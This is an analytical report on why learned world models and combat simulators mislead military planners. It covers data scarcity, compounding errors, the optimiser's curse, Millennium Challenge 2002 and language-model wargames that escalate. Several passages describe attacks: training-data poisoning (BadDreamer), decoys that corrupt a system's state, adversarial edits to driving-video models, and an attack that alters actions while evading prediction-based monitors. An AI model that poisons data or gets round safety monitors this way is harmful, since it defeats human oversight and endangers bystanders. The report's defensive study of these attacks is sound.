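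### Why learning from data does not remove the difficulty

A learned world model could find patterns in combat records without assuming any of Lanchester's laws, but those records are scarce. Dinges had 14 usable days of data from Kursk, too few to estimate separate coefficients for soldiers, tanks and artillery. By comparison, Meta's robot-arm model learned from nearly 900,000 recorded steps, all for one type of arm.

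A model could learn from the hundreds of smaller fights in each day of a battle, but those fights share the same armies, weapons, weather and commanders. Training on ten thousand skirmishes from one campaign would therefore help it predict fights in that campaign much more than fights in a different war.

Past commanders' choices also distort the data that a world model needs to predict the effects of actions. Commanders send more troops where they expect harder fighting, so a model trained on the results could learn that reinforcing a sector raises casualties there, when the expected casualties were the reason for reinforcing it. Pincombe and colleagues discuss whether this might explain why the Kursk data support the logarithmic law, but they doubt this explanation. The standard remedy is to assign troops to sectors at random, which no commander would agree to do.

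Records can also omit what matters most. For most of the battle of Kursk, the weight of small-arms ammunition that the Germans used each day was unrelated to the number of German soldiers, even counting only those in the fighting. That weight multiplied by the number of Soviet soldiers correlated closely with Soviet losses (0.89). A simulator state that records only how many soldiers are present would omit how much they are shooting.

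The war in Ukraine is a much richer source of training data. Zabrodskyi and colleagues describe a front covered by so many drones and other sensors that units find it very hard to stay hidden. A model could learn from those sensors' recordings how vehicles move, how they react to an attack and whether a strike hit. It could learn much less about why a unit moved. The public has partial data on Russian losses but almost nothing on Ukrainian positions, decisions or setbacks, and Zabrodskyi and colleagues could not publish Ukraine's losses, though they had seen them. Ukraine's own engineers could train a model on more data, but they would have to infer the Russian orders for most of the fighting.

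The war also kept changing. Ukraine matched Russia's artillery fire for about six weeks, then ran short of ammunition, and by June 2022 Russia was firing ten times as much. A model trained on the battle for Kyiv would have learned from conditions that no longer held by the summer. *War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a dissertation by a former naval officer, concludes that data is the main constraint on military AI in general. For agents that learn by trial and error, it found that the lack of realistic simulators and operational data makes it hard to transfer their skills to the real world.

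### An enemy that hides, adapts and reads forecasts

Predictions get worse quickly once an opponent is out of sight. If a drone loses track of a tank company that can travel at 20 kilometres an hour, ten minutes later the company could be anywhere in an area of about 35 square kilometres. After an hour, the area is more than 1,250 square kilometres, because it grows with the square of the time. Roads and terrain rule out much of it, and a good model would learn which parts, but the enemy also knows the likely routes and may avoid them.

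The learned model of StarCraft II described earlier faced a mild form of this problem, which remembering past observations reduced but did not remove. The game has fixed rules and a fixed list of units, and researchers can replay a finished game to see what the other player was hiding. An army has to wait for its enemy's archives to learn this about a battle, and the combined database for Kursk was not finished until 53 years after the fighting.

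Even complete records of an enemy's past operations can mislead. According to CNAS (2022), another Washington think tank, Russia's plan for invading Ukraine in 2022 did not reflect its own strategy, doctrine, exercises or earlier operations. A model that had learned perfectly how Russian forces normally attack would have predicted a more competent invasion.

Forecasts can also change the events they predict. The early American estimates for the Gulf War probably assumed a frontal attack by one Army corps and the Marines. Partly because of the expected casualties, the Bush administration approved a larger force and an attack around the flank. Comparing those estimates with the 519 casualties is therefore unfair, since the United States never carried out the plan they described. The change of plan does not excuse Third Army's forecast, however, because it was still predicting 20,000 casualties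 in mid-February, long after the change.

In Ukraine, the effect may have been the opposite. O'Brien argues that pessimism about the country's chances restricted military aid before the invasion, which would have made the pessimistic forecast more likely to come true. Renz considers this difficult to verify. If O'Brien is right, a forecast can help produce the evidence that seems to confirm it, and a model trained on that evidence would learn the result as a fact about the two armies.

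### When a wrong model can still rank plans

These problems affect some predictions more than others. The range of an aircraft, the time a column needs to reach a river and the area that a radar covers depend mostly on physics and geography, and armies can measure them repeatedly in peacetime. An enemy can still spoil these predictions by jamming the radar or blowing up a bridge on the column's route. Forecasts of a war's length can be much less accurate. In 1991, Third Army's operations officer expected the ground war to last three to four weeks, but it lasted 100 hours. The forecast was five to seven times too long, though this was still a far smaller error than the one in the casualty forecast.

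Errors in this part of a model are also easier to find. *What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times?* (Chretien, 2026) describes turning a board game about military supply into a hand-built computer simulation. The first version measured supply routes in straight lines and ignored obstacles such as mountains, a mistake anyone with a map can spot. Chretien, a retired Army simulation officer, used the repeated runs to find such faults and says they were not an attempt to predict a real war.

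Defenders of combat models make a broader argument, which is that a planner only needs to know which plan is better. A bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too high still shows correctly which of two people is heavier. To see when this works for plans, let $V$ be a plan's true value, $M$ the score the model gives it, and $e = M - V$ the model's error. If the model prefers plan A to plan B, it is right when

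$$M_A - M_B > e_A - e_B$$

If the model makes the same error for both plans, the errors cancel, however large they are. Plan A is better as long as its predicted lead is larger than the difference between the errors.

When planners use a model to compare two plans, its errors are most likely to cancel if the plans are nearly alike. For example, the model will make mostly the same errors on two supply routes through the same valley, for the same trucks on the same day. Biddle made this kind of comparison with a combat simulator after the Gulf War, holding the troops' skill fixed and removing the coalition's advanced technology. Simulated American losses rose to about ten times the real figure. This result is more believable than a forecast of total losses in a future war, although it still depends on how the simulator represents skill and technology.

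*IFPV*, the Chinese experiment with a predicting enemy, also offers some support. Success rates depended heavily on the simulated enemy, but at each level of difficulty, one of the three planners' plans did best against every enemy. Second and third place were less stable. At the easy level, Qwen's plan beat DeepSeek's against the weakest enemy but did far worse than DeepSeek's against the other two. All these battles also took place in one simulator, so they cannot show whether its rules rank the plans wrongly.

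Ranking fails when the model's errors favour one kind of plan. Davis and Blumenthal describe a long dispute over whether the A-10, an attack aircraft, should be the first or the last to go in a round of cuts. Simulations could not settle it because most or all of them left out some of the ways air power affects a ground battle, such as disrupting the enemy's movement and supplies. An aircraft that is good at those things will rank too low however many times an analyst runs the model. Light infantry likewise always did poorly in comparisons that gave each unit a fixed score, but could look highly cost-effective for some missions once the analysis included terrain. In a headquarters, a simulator would probably underrate plans that rely on surprise, because surprise is much harder to simulate than force size.

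An error that is the same for every plan can also change the choice when the objective combines different things. In the earlier convoy example, where a lost truck counts as 40 tonnes of supplies, the model put the chance of trouble at 20% in the valley and 10% in the hills. The hill road scored 56 points and the valley road 50. If the true chances are half as large, 10% and 5%, the model has exaggerated both risks by the same factor and still ranked them correctly. But the true scores are then 75 for the valley and 68 for the hills, so the model has recommended the wrong road. To weigh risk against supplies, planners need roughly correct probabilities as well as a correct ranking of the risks.

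Checking a ranking of plans against real events is harder than checking a forecast, because an army carries out only one of its plans. Nobody knows what losses a frontal attack on Kuwait would have caused. The three laws fitted to Iwo Jima disagree about whether a large or a small landing is better, and data from the battle cannot establish which ranking is right.

A staff can vary the doubtful assumptions and see whether the best plan stays best. Davis and Blumenthal recommended something close to this when they urged the Pentagon to treat models less as "answer machines" and more as tools for exploration. If the flank attack ranks first whether the enemy fights hard or surrenders, the staff can choose it without knowing the enemy's will to fight. If it ranks first only when the enemy surrenders, the staff needs to learn more about that will or prepare a second plan. Russia's planners relied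 on surveys that portrayed Ukrainians as politically apathetic, and Zabrodskyi and colleagues identify the lack of any fallback plan as the greatest weakness of the invasion.

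## How does a wrong prediction become a harmful action?

A wrong prediction does harm only if it changes what someone does. In the earlier convoy example, with a lost truck counted as 10 tonnes, the model predicted a 20% chance of trouble in the valley, so the valley road scored 80 points and the hill road 71. If the true chance is 25%, the valley road should score 75, and the convoy still takes the better road. If the true chance is 30%, the valley road should score 70, and the convoy takes the worse road. Wang and colleagues call an error "decision critical" if it changes a choice that matters for safety, such as which plan ranks first.

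A system that uses a world model can be divided into six stages. In an invented example, a drone is following an enemy supply truck, and software uses a world model to time a strike for when the truck is alone.

| Stage | What happens in the example |
|---|---|
| Data and observations | The training footage shows many army trucks but few local buses, which look similar from above |
| State and memory | The truck stops under some trees, a bus drives out, and the system records the bus as the truck |
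| Dynamics and imagination | The model predicts that the vehicle will drive on to an empty stretch of road, as supply trucks usually do |
| Evaluation and planning | The planner compares strike times and picks one when the predicted road is empty |
| Action and control | The weapon takes 40 seconds to arrive, and by then the bus has pulled in at a crowded stop |
| Feedback and update | The log records a destroyed truck, and developers add the footage to the training data |

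An investigator who knew only the outcome might blame the planner or the 40-second delay. Wang and colleagues attribute a failure to the earliest stage at which safety-relevant information went wrong, which here is the training footage. Applying that rule requires records from every stage. They found few studies that follow an error from a prediction to its consequences, and most experiments cover only one or two steps in that sequence.

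An error can also enter after the prediction, when the planner chooses an action. If its objective gives no weight to bystanders, it may choose a crowded road even when the forecast is perfect.

### Bad data and a wrong starting state

More footage would not necessarily have prevented the mistake. A model needs examples of the actions it will evaluate, so ten thousand hours of video of an intact bridge teach it little about what happens when a shell hits the bridge. One defence is to collect data where the model is weakest. Wang and colleagues cite WAKER, which chooses training environments by the model's estimated error in them and made models more robust to changes of environment. An army can use this approach on its own training grounds, but it cannot collect more examples of enemy ambushes on demand.

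An enemy may also corrupt the training data. In BadDreamer, one of the attack studies that Wang and colleagues review, corrupted training examples taught a driving model to leave a visible rider out of its forecasts. A second system, which learned to steer using that model, then planned routes that did not avoid the rider, even though nobody had tampered with its steering examples. No vehicle drove the planned routes in the experiment.

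Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* that one corrupted video generator can produce many artificial training examples, and that the systems that learn from them inherit the fault without encountering the original attack. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) warns that a generator's ordinary faults can spread in the same way.

*Data provenance* is a record of where each item came from, who labelled it and what anyone changed. It does not stop an attack, but according to Wang and colleagues it helps developers trace suspicious behaviour to particular items, quarantine them and return to an earlier version of the model. Provenance records cannot show what is missing, so the footage with too few buses, which was authentic, would pass every check. Filters that remove unusual items can also remove examples of emergency stops or half-hidden pedestrians,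 which a model needs to learn what danger looks like.

Even a well-trained model will give a wrong forecast if it starts from a wrong state. If video arrives five seconds late, a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second is 75 metres from where the system places it. The system needs memory to keep track of a truck hidden under trees, but if it relies too much on memory, it will keep a gun on its map after the crew has moved it.

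Decoys work by corrupting the state, which is the model's estimate of the current situation. Wang and colleagues describe physical trials in which objects placed near a parked car distorted a driving system's record of that car's past movement. This changed where the system expected the parked car to go, and so changed the route the system planned for itself. The researchers did not let it drive that route.

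Comparing several sensors is a partial defence. A dummy tank that looks real to a camera may be too cold in infrared. But the sensors' readings can agree and still be wrong, especially if the enemy knows which sensors the system compares. In another study that Wang and colleagues cite, attackers trained a program to make a system's estimate of its state inaccurate without failing the system's own error check. Stricter checks would catch more decoys but also reject more real tanks.

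### Small errors over many steps

A rollout uses each prediction as the input to the next, so errors build up. If each step is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that every step is right is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60 \qquad\qquad 0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$$

for ten steps and fifty steps. To get all fifty right nine times out of ten, the model would need to be right 99.8% of the time at each step. Over the 350,000 quarter-second steps in a day, even 99.999% accuracy per step would leave the whole rollout right only 3% of the time.

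This calculation counts every error as equally bad, but some errors shrink and others grow. Let $e_t$ be the error in a vehicle's predicted position after $t$ steps. If each step adds a new error $d$ and multiplies the existing error by $g$, then

$$e_{t+1} = g\,e_t + d$$

Suppose $d$ is one metre. If $g$ is 0.9, the error never exceeds 10 metres, however long the rollout. If $g$ is 1.1, the error reaches 16 metres after ten steps and more than a kilometre after fifty. A model that has learned that trucks stay on roads can keep $g$ below 1 for sideways drift. In battles, $g$ is often above 1. For example, a company that reaches a bridge ten minutes late may find that the enemy has blown it up, and the rest of the forecast, which assumed the company would cross, no longer applies.

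The usual defence is to keep rollouts short and replan often. Wang and colleagues cite MBPO, a study that worked out how the useful length of a rollout depends on the model's error. But a short rollout cannot include a danger that comes after it ends. A ten-minute forecast could show a safe drive into the valley but end before the enemy blocks the only way out.

### Futures that look right

Checking a video rollout by eye helps only if wrong futures look wrong.

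*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a benchmark called Physics-IQ. The researchers made 396 eight-second videos by filming 66 physical events, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the way, twice from each of three angles. Each model received the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of that clip, and generated the next five seconds. The score measured how closely the generated video matched the real one in its pixels and in where, when and how much movement occurred. A score of 100 meant that the generated video was as close to the real one as two real takes of the same event were to each other.

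The best of the eight models, a version of Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, at 10.0, although its videos looked the most realistic. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was used to pick the generated video from a pair, it correctly identified Sora's 55.6% of the time, barely better than guessing.

Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy, and Tran describes the two as essentially uncorrelated. Eight models are too few to establish that they are unrelated, since even a correlation of 0.7 would have fallen just short of significance. Sora also lost points for cutting to new camera angles, which is more a failure to follow instructions than a failure of physics. The models' individual mistakes are better evidence that a realistic-looking video can show something physically impossible. In one test, someone lowers a burning match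 into a glass of water. A model from the company Runway generated a candle that appeared from nowhere and caught fire, though each frame looked realistic.

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) corrected 57.6% of the benchmark's samples, mostly for unclear instructions or movement unrelated to the experiment. It then tested six newer models, which scored between 25.3 and 34.8 with improved instructions. A version of NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 29.1. The scoring formula also changed, so these scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, but they are still far below 100. The test did not include Google's newer Genie 4.

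When another company runs a model, test results may not apply to the model that users get a few months later. Sora 2 scored about 41 in a single run in October 2025, but only about 16 in December and again in April 2026, with the same instructions.

Driving models make similar mistakes. In *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents* (2025), Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues generated driving and robot scenes with six models and had AI judges score them from 1 to 4. The average scores ranged from 2.3 to 2.7. In the videos, a car suddenly appeared from behind a truck, another changed direction between frames, and traffic lights floated in the air. The researchers consider human judges more reliable than the AI judges they used, and the models are now old. Such errors can still affect decisions, because a planner cannot avoid a car that the model has left out.

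*From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (2026) argues that realistic images are necessary for a world model but not sufficient. The tests support the claim that they are not sufficient, but the claim that they are necessary is harder to defend, since MuZero reached superhuman play with a model that produced no images.

The effect of a wrong prediction also depends on which part of the model failed. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) distinguishes between the encoder, which interprets the scene, the part that predicts how the scene will change, and the decoder, which draws the result. Errors in the encoder carry through to everything after it. If only the decoder fails, the video misleads a person watching it but doesn't affect a planner that works directly from the model's abstract state.

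An attacker can deliberately cause errors that look realistic. In *When World Models Dream Wrong*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) made small changes to the map and object data given to two driving-video models. The videos lost little quality by standard measures, but vehicles disappeared or changed type, and a green light turned red. Volunteers with driving experience judged the stronger form of the attack successful in 55% of videos from the newer model and 41% from the older one. GPT-5, applying the same criteria, judged it successful in 30% and 19%, so an automated check would have missed many of the distortions that people noticed. The study gives no comparable figures for unaltered videos, so some of the 55% may be faults the model would have produced anyway.

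The attack had a small measured effect on planning. The average error in a planned path rose from 0.29 to 0.33 metres, and the collision rate from 0.15% to 0.19%. The abstract's figure of about 20% worse planning seems to be the average of those two relative increases. A vehicle detector trained partly on the altered videos scored about one point lower on a 100-point scale than one trained on clean videos. No car drove any of the planned paths. The attack required full access to the model's internal workings, which an enemy would have if a military built its system on a published model.

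### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

A planner who picks the plan with the highest score tends to pick one that the model has overrated. Suppose that 100 plans each have a 50% chance of success. The model's estimates are right on average, but each has a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The plan with the highest estimate will appear to have about a 75% chance of success, but it will still fail half the time. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimiser's curse* in 2006.

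It gets worse as the planner searches more plans. If $N$ plans are equally good and their errors are independent, the best one appears, on average, to succeed

$$50\% + 10\% \times m_N$$

of the time, where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for ten plans, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

Real plans differ in quality, so in the last two columns of this table their true chances of success are also assumed to vary, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points around 50%.

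| Plans compared | Apparent success of the best-looking plan, if all are equally good | Apparent success, if plans differ | True success, if plans differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 67% | 53% |
| 100 | 75% | 78% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 86% | 57% |

Searching more plans finds better ones when the plans differ. Going from 10 plans to 1,000 raises the true chance of success by about 4 percentage points, but it raises the apparent chance by 19. The larger search would mislead a commander who would attack with an 80% chance of success but not with a 57% chance. The effect is weaker when plans are nearly alike and share the same errors.

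The problem is more serious if the model predicts some kinds of plan more accurately than others. Suppose 50 familiar plans each have a true 50% chance of success, and the model's errors about them have a standard deviation of 5 points. Another 50 plans are unlike anything in the training data. Their true chance is only 40%, and the errors have a standard deviation of 15 points. On average, the highest predicted chance of success will be 61% among the familiar plans and 74% among the unfamiliar ones, so the planner will usually choose a worse plan. Engineers call it *model exploitation* when a planner picks actions that look good only because the model is wrong about them.

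Learned world models are especially vulnerable to exploitation by a planner because their errors tend to be largest where data are scarce. But a planner can also exploit a hand-built combat simulator, for example by relying on a missile that the rules overrate. In a language-model wargame, it may exploit weaknesses in the opponent, as when plans that usually failed against fixed rules succeeded against GLM-5. The squad at West Point, by contrast, may have earned more by creeping forward than by attacking. If so, the fault was in the rewards, and a perfect simulator would not have fixed it.

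Ordinary accuracy tests can miss the problem. In an experiment that Wang and colleagues describe, researchers altered a model of a cart balancing a pole, and it then controlled the cart much worse, but its accuracy on recorded data did not fall. Recorded data mostly cover actions that someone has already taken, while a planner looks for new ones.

### Checking the winning plan

Part of the error takes little computation to remove. If a planner simulates each plan only 25 times, the estimate for a plan with a 50% chance of success has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points from luck alone, even in a perfect simulator. Simulating the top-scoring plan again with fresh random draws corrects for that luck. It does not correct errors in the model, because every new run repeats them.

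A second model can catch some of those mistakes if it makes different ones. For the plan that appears to succeed 75% of the time but really succeeds 50% of the time, a second model with unrelated errors of the same size would estimate 50% on average. If the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both learned from the same campaign, the second estimate would average about 63% and seem to partly confirm the first.

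The ensembles described earlier apply the same idea with several networks, and the planner can subtract a penalty from the score of plans on which the networks disagree. In the example with familiar and unfamiliar plans, suppose the penalty is twice the standard deviation of the error. The best familiar plan drops from 61 to 51 points and the best unfamiliar one from 74 to 44, so the planner now chooses the familiar plan, which is the better one.

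A method called MOPO applies such a penalty while a policy trains on imagined experience. In simulated control tasks, it outperformed earlier methods that also learned from a fixed set of records. But the penalty works only if the networks' predictions differ where they are wrong. If all the networks learned the same mistake, the estimated error for the unfamiliar plans might be 5 points instead of 15. The best of those plans would then score 64 and win again. Wang and colleagues cite a later study, COMBO, which reported that unreliable uncertainty estimates made performance worse in some cases. Berger and colleagues' findings on long rollouts are consistent with this.

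The penalty also has a military drawback because it favours plans that resemble past operations, which the enemy has seen too. A planner with a large penalty would tend to reject a surprise attack because nobody has tried it before, even though its novelty may be the reason it would work.

Staffs could instead move all the estimates towards the average. In the table's example with 100 plans that differ, the highest estimate is 28 points above the average. One fifth of that lead is real, so the corrected estimate is about 56%. The fraction depends on how much the plans truly differ and how large the model's errors are. A robotics laboratory can measure both by running many plans on a real robot, but an army has very little data for this because it carries out only one plan per battle.

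### From simulation to the real world

Much of the sim-to-real gap comes from what the simulation left out. Suppose a model predicts that a truck will cover 9 kilometres in ten minutes, but the truck covers only 6. If the road was muddy and the model had learned only from dry roads, the model was wrong. If a faulty throttle kept the truck from reaching the planned speed, the model may have been right about what the truck would have done at that speed. More data on muddy roads would fix the first problem but not the second. Wang and colleagues point out that telling these cases apart requires a record of both the command and what the vehicle did.

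Developers of AI pilots vary the conditions in the simulation, but this covers only the conditions they think of. The TRANSIC method lets people correct a real robot as it works and uses their corrections to find where the simulation went wrong. An army could use this method with a supply truck on a training ground, but to use it on an enemy's reaction to an attack, it would have to make the attack. Tran warns that slightly wrong physics in training could become a fault that no operator can see and investigators would struggle to trace after an accident.

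An *independent monitor* watches the system while it runs and can stop it or switch to a safer controller. One kind compares the world model's predictions with what the sensors record next. In a study that Wang and colleagues cite, such a monitor detected changes in a simulated system and unexpected forces on a real quadcopter. The study did not test whether the aircraft could then recover, and an alarm may come too late to help.

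Another kind of monitor allows an action only if a backup controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards. Engineers can sometimes prove that this works, but the proof depends on assumptions about the vehicle and the largest disturbance it will meet. Wind-tunnel tests and weather records can support those assumptions for wind, but an enemy has a strong incentive to exceed the assumed limit.

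A monitor also needs a source of information independent of the planner's. If it relies on the same world model, it will also treat the bus as a truck and classify the strike as safe. Liu and colleagues use the term "predictive safety illusion" for cases where a confident but wrong prediction makes a dangerous action look certified. A monitor that checks only the predicted future could also miss changes to the actions themselves. Wang and colleagues describe an attack on models that predict the future and choose actions together. The attack changed the actions but left the predicted futures nearly the same. They did not test it against a separate monitor, but one that used its own sensors to check the actions would have a better chance of detecting the attack.

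### Feedback that hides the mistake

A system could learn from its errors if they were recorded as errors. But suppose it recommends strikes on 100 vehicles it has identified as trucks, and 10 of them are buses. If the wrecks look alike from the air, the log will list 100 destroyed trucks. Retraining on that log would give the model 10 more examples of buses labelled as trucks and make the same mistake more likely. The log would also omit any vehicles that the system wrongly left alone, because nobody went to look at them.

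Human corrections can also make the log misleading. Suppose the software recommends the valley road, but an officer sends the convoy through the hills and it arrives safely. If the log pairs the recommendation with the outcome, the model will learn that the valley was safe. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish the action a system proposed from the action someone took. They cite simulated experiments in which how researchers labelled these interventions affected what the system learned.

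A world model retrained on this month's fighting may get worse at predicting what happens in conditions it used to handle, such as snow. Wang and colleagues found studies that measure how well world models retain old skills after an update, but little evidence on whether the models remain safe. An attacker could also corrupt the data used in an update. In one simulated study, this changed the world model and made the system that used it perform worse.

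Developers can keep new data separate until someone has checked it, rerun old tests after each update and save earlier versions of the world model. But restoring an earlier version does not repair policies trained on the faulty one. Developers would first have to discover the fault and then identify those policies. In the example, discovering the fault would probably take a report from someone on the ground who knew that the vehicle was a bus.

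## How could leaders misuse simulated outcomes, or be led by them to escalate?

A leader who has already decided to attack can use a simulation to justify the decision without faking any results. Someone has to choose the model's assumptions, the objective and the opponent's behaviour, and changing any of these can change which plan ranks first.

### Getting the answer a leader wants

In the convoy example, suppose the staff counts a lost truck as 40 tonnes of supplies. The hill road then scores 56 and the valley road 50, but the commander wants the valley road because it is faster. Any one of three changes would make the software recommend it:

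| Change | Valley road | Hill road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | **56** |
| Count a lost truck as 20 tonnes | **70** | 66 |
| Halve the predicted chance of trouble on both roads | **75** | 68 |
| Assume that the enemy is watching the hills | **100** | 32 |

Each change could be honest, since new trucks may have arrived or a scout may have seen the enemy in the hills. The new number alone does not show whether a change was a correction or an excuse, so it helps to know whether the staff made it before or after seeing the ranking. A leader could alter graver settings in the same way, such as the number of civilian deaths a plan may cause.

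Selective reporting can mislead even if nobody changes the simulator's settings. If a plan succeeds in only 20% of simulated battles, ten runs will include at least one success 89% of the time. A briefing could then show only a successful battle.

The type of system affects how easily an outsider could detect tampering. In a hand-built combat simulator, someone would have to edit a rule, and an analyst can find the change. In a language-model wargame, one extra sentence in the instructions may be enough to skew the result. With a learned world model, a staff could leave lost battles out of the training data, or train several versions and keep the one that favours the plan. This would be especially hard to detect because all the remaining data would be genuine.

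### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known case involved combat simulators and human controllers, not a learned world model. In 2001, US Joint Forces Command, which developed new ways of fighting for all the armed services, held an exercise called Unified Vision. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the enemy side. According to War on the Rocks, the controllers told him that the American side had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles, although its commander never knew where they were. The controllers had assumed that future sensors would find them. The command then told Congress that the exercise had corroborated its ideas. When Van Riper objected, he was promised that the next one would be "a free play and honest exercise".

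The next one was Millennium Challenge, in July and August 2002. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes it as the largest joint experiment the United States had ever conducted, with more than 13,500 personnel at 25 locations and both live and simulated forces. It cost $250 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test*. It was meant to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning quickly with the help of better information. The scenario was set in the Persian Gulf in 2007.

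Red struck first, sinking sixteen Blue warships with a mass missile attack, according to the encyclopedia article *Millennium Challenge 2002*. The organisers suspended the exercise, restored Blue's fleet and restarted.

The Pentagon has since declassified Van Riper's report from that August, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002). It compares the controllers' ruling on the losses with the judgment of a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience. The controllers counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper, they had worked backwards from the number of ships Blue needed to continue.

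The simulation did have a fault that helped Red. Blue's missiles could not shoot down air-launched missiles. When the naval officer corrected for this by removing every hit from those missiles, Blue lost one fewer ship, a far smaller change than the controllers' ruling had made.

From 29 July, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave orders directly to Red's forces. Blue's air strikes had missed some of Red's air defences, and real paratroopers were due to jump on schedule, so the controllers planned to switch off the remaining defences. The controllers also refused to let Red use chemical weapons, saying this did not fit the character of Red's commander. Van Riper replied that the description they had given him included it. Blue could not gather enough force to take four defended islands, so the controllers had the troops on two of them surrender. Blue also could not find Red's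 commander in the simulation, so the staff scripted his location every day until a planned raid killed him.

Some of this scripting affected the ideas the exercise was meant to assess. One was "operational net assessment", which relied on a database to help Blue understand its enemy. Blue's commander cited the plan for a special forces raid as evidence that the method worked. According to Van Riper, the controllers had given the information behind the plan directly to Blue's staff, and someone later "reverse-engineered" the plan to connect it to the database.

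General Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, replied that Millennium Challenge was "first and foremost" an experiment, as quoted in the blog post *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006). Restarting was also reasonable, because thousands of people were in the field and sending them home after one lost battle would have wasted most of the exercise. The organisers could have restored Blue's fleet, let Blue learn from the defeat and let Red try something else. Instead, they constrained Red's play "to the point where the end state was scripted", as the official report acknowledged in a passage quoted in the encyclopedia article.

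Van Riper allowed that this scripted exercise may have helped develop some procedures. Such an exercise can still be useful training, but it cannot show that a concept works against an enemy who is trying to win. Yet according to *Millennium Challenge 2002*, a command spokesman said that Millennium Challenge had validated all the major concepts, and that recommendations on doctrine, training and procurement would go to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. An Air Force general told Air & Space Forces Magazine that stealth aircraft had been able to "kick down the door" of the enemy's air defences. It is unclear whether those defences included any that the controllers had switched off.

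Although Van Riper was a participant with a grievance and calls his own evaluations subjective, he quotes the controllers' messages at length, and the official report conceded his central point about scripting. Red's first victory was a reason to investigate the danger to a real American fleet, but it did not prove that the fleet would have sunk, because nobody had validated the simulation against such a battle. The scripted second half could not show whether Blue had overcome that danger.

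### Striking first because of a forecast

Van Riper, who commanded Red, also explains why it attacked first. The United States had announced a policy of pre-emption, Blue already had major forces in the Gulf, and Blue had issued demands with a deadline of 27 July. Red had tried twice to open talks and failed. When more amphibious ships entered the Gulf early that morning, Van Riper saw no option but to strike.

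Red treated a predicted attack as a fact. The prediction was probably right, because the exercise needed a war and, as Van Riper notes, the organisers could not have let negotiations succeed. But once Red had struck, nobody could find out what Blue would have done when the deadline passed.

A government that forecasts an attack and waits will learn whether it was right. If it strikes first, the enemy will probably fight back even if it had not planned to attack, and the retaliation can look like proof of hostile intent. Captured documents may later show what the enemy had planned, but too late to prevent the war. A world model trained on records of such wars could learn that its warnings are always followed by fighting, because the records would contain no case in which a government acted on a warning and then recognised it as false.

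Even a forecasting system with a good record can raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one crisis in 100 would lead to an enemy attack, and a model predicts 95% of those attacks but also predicts an attack in 5% of the other crises. In 10,000 crises, it would give 95 correct warnings and 495 false ones. A leader who received a warning would face only a 16% chance of attack, even though the vendor could truthfully describe the model as 95% accurate.

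Whether that chance justifies striking first depends on a second forecast, of what the war would cost. Let $C_1$ be the cost of a war that the country starts and $C_2$ the cost of one that the enemy starts. If $p$ is the chance that the enemy will attack, and peace costs nothing, striking first has the lower expected cost only when

$$p > \frac{C_1}{C_2}$$

If war would bring losses of 80 after a first strike and 100 after an enemy attack, striking first would reduce expected losses only if the chance of attack exceeded 80%. If the chance after a warning is 16%, waiting has an expected loss of 16, compared with 80 for striking. But if a combat simulator predicts a quick victory and puts the losses from striking first, $C_1$, at only 10, the threshold falls to 10% and the same warning seems to justify war. A leader could therefore strike first because of an overconfident forecast of victory,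 such as Russia's ten-day plan for Ukraine, even if the warning system worked as designed.

The calculation leaves out the law, the suffering of the other side and any chance to negotiate. It also treats $p$ as fixed, although the enemy may be making the same calculation. If each side knows the other might strike because of a forecast, both have more reason to expect an attack.

In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real American attack would be much larger and rightly did not recommend retaliation. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* recounts the incident and says it is unclear whether an AI system would have done the same, given that Soviet doctrine probably called for immediate retaliation. Other sensors could look for the reported missiles within minutes, but there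 is no comparable way to check a forecast that the enemy will attack next week.

### Developing weapons with fewer tests

World models might also help a government acquire the weapons it wants to use. Tran argues that few have been able to simulate weapons credibly because it required access to real systems for testing and years of expertise to write the software. A general model of how physical systems behave could reduce both requirements. For example, a state might use it to predict how a structure fails without first building a specialised simulator. Data and computing power would then matter more than test ranges, so Tran expects less capable states to develop advanced weapons faster.

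Tran makes a related argument about cyberattacks on power stations and factories. Breaking into the control system is often easier than working out how to cause a particular physical effect. A model trained on industrial data might make the second task easier, although attackers would still have to study the specific target.

For weapons, Tran's main qualification is that developers would still need to check the predictions against reality. This is a serious limit because general models learn mostly from ordinary scenes, and video models often get the physics wrong even there. Records of nuclear and hypersonic tests are largely secret, so a state without its own would be relying on the model where it had the least data. Tran cites no weapon developed this way. A state could more plausibly use a model for the more modest task of discarding poor designs, then spend its few physical tests on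 the promising ones.

### Language models in simulated crises

Simulation software might also be biased towards escalation, apart from how people choose its settings or act on its forecasts. The public evidence on this comes almost entirely from language-model wargames.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of a language model play eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, the countries chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear strike, and another language model, GPT-3.5, then described the consequences. The paper calls this second model a "world model", but it was a general-purpose language model following written instructions. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times.

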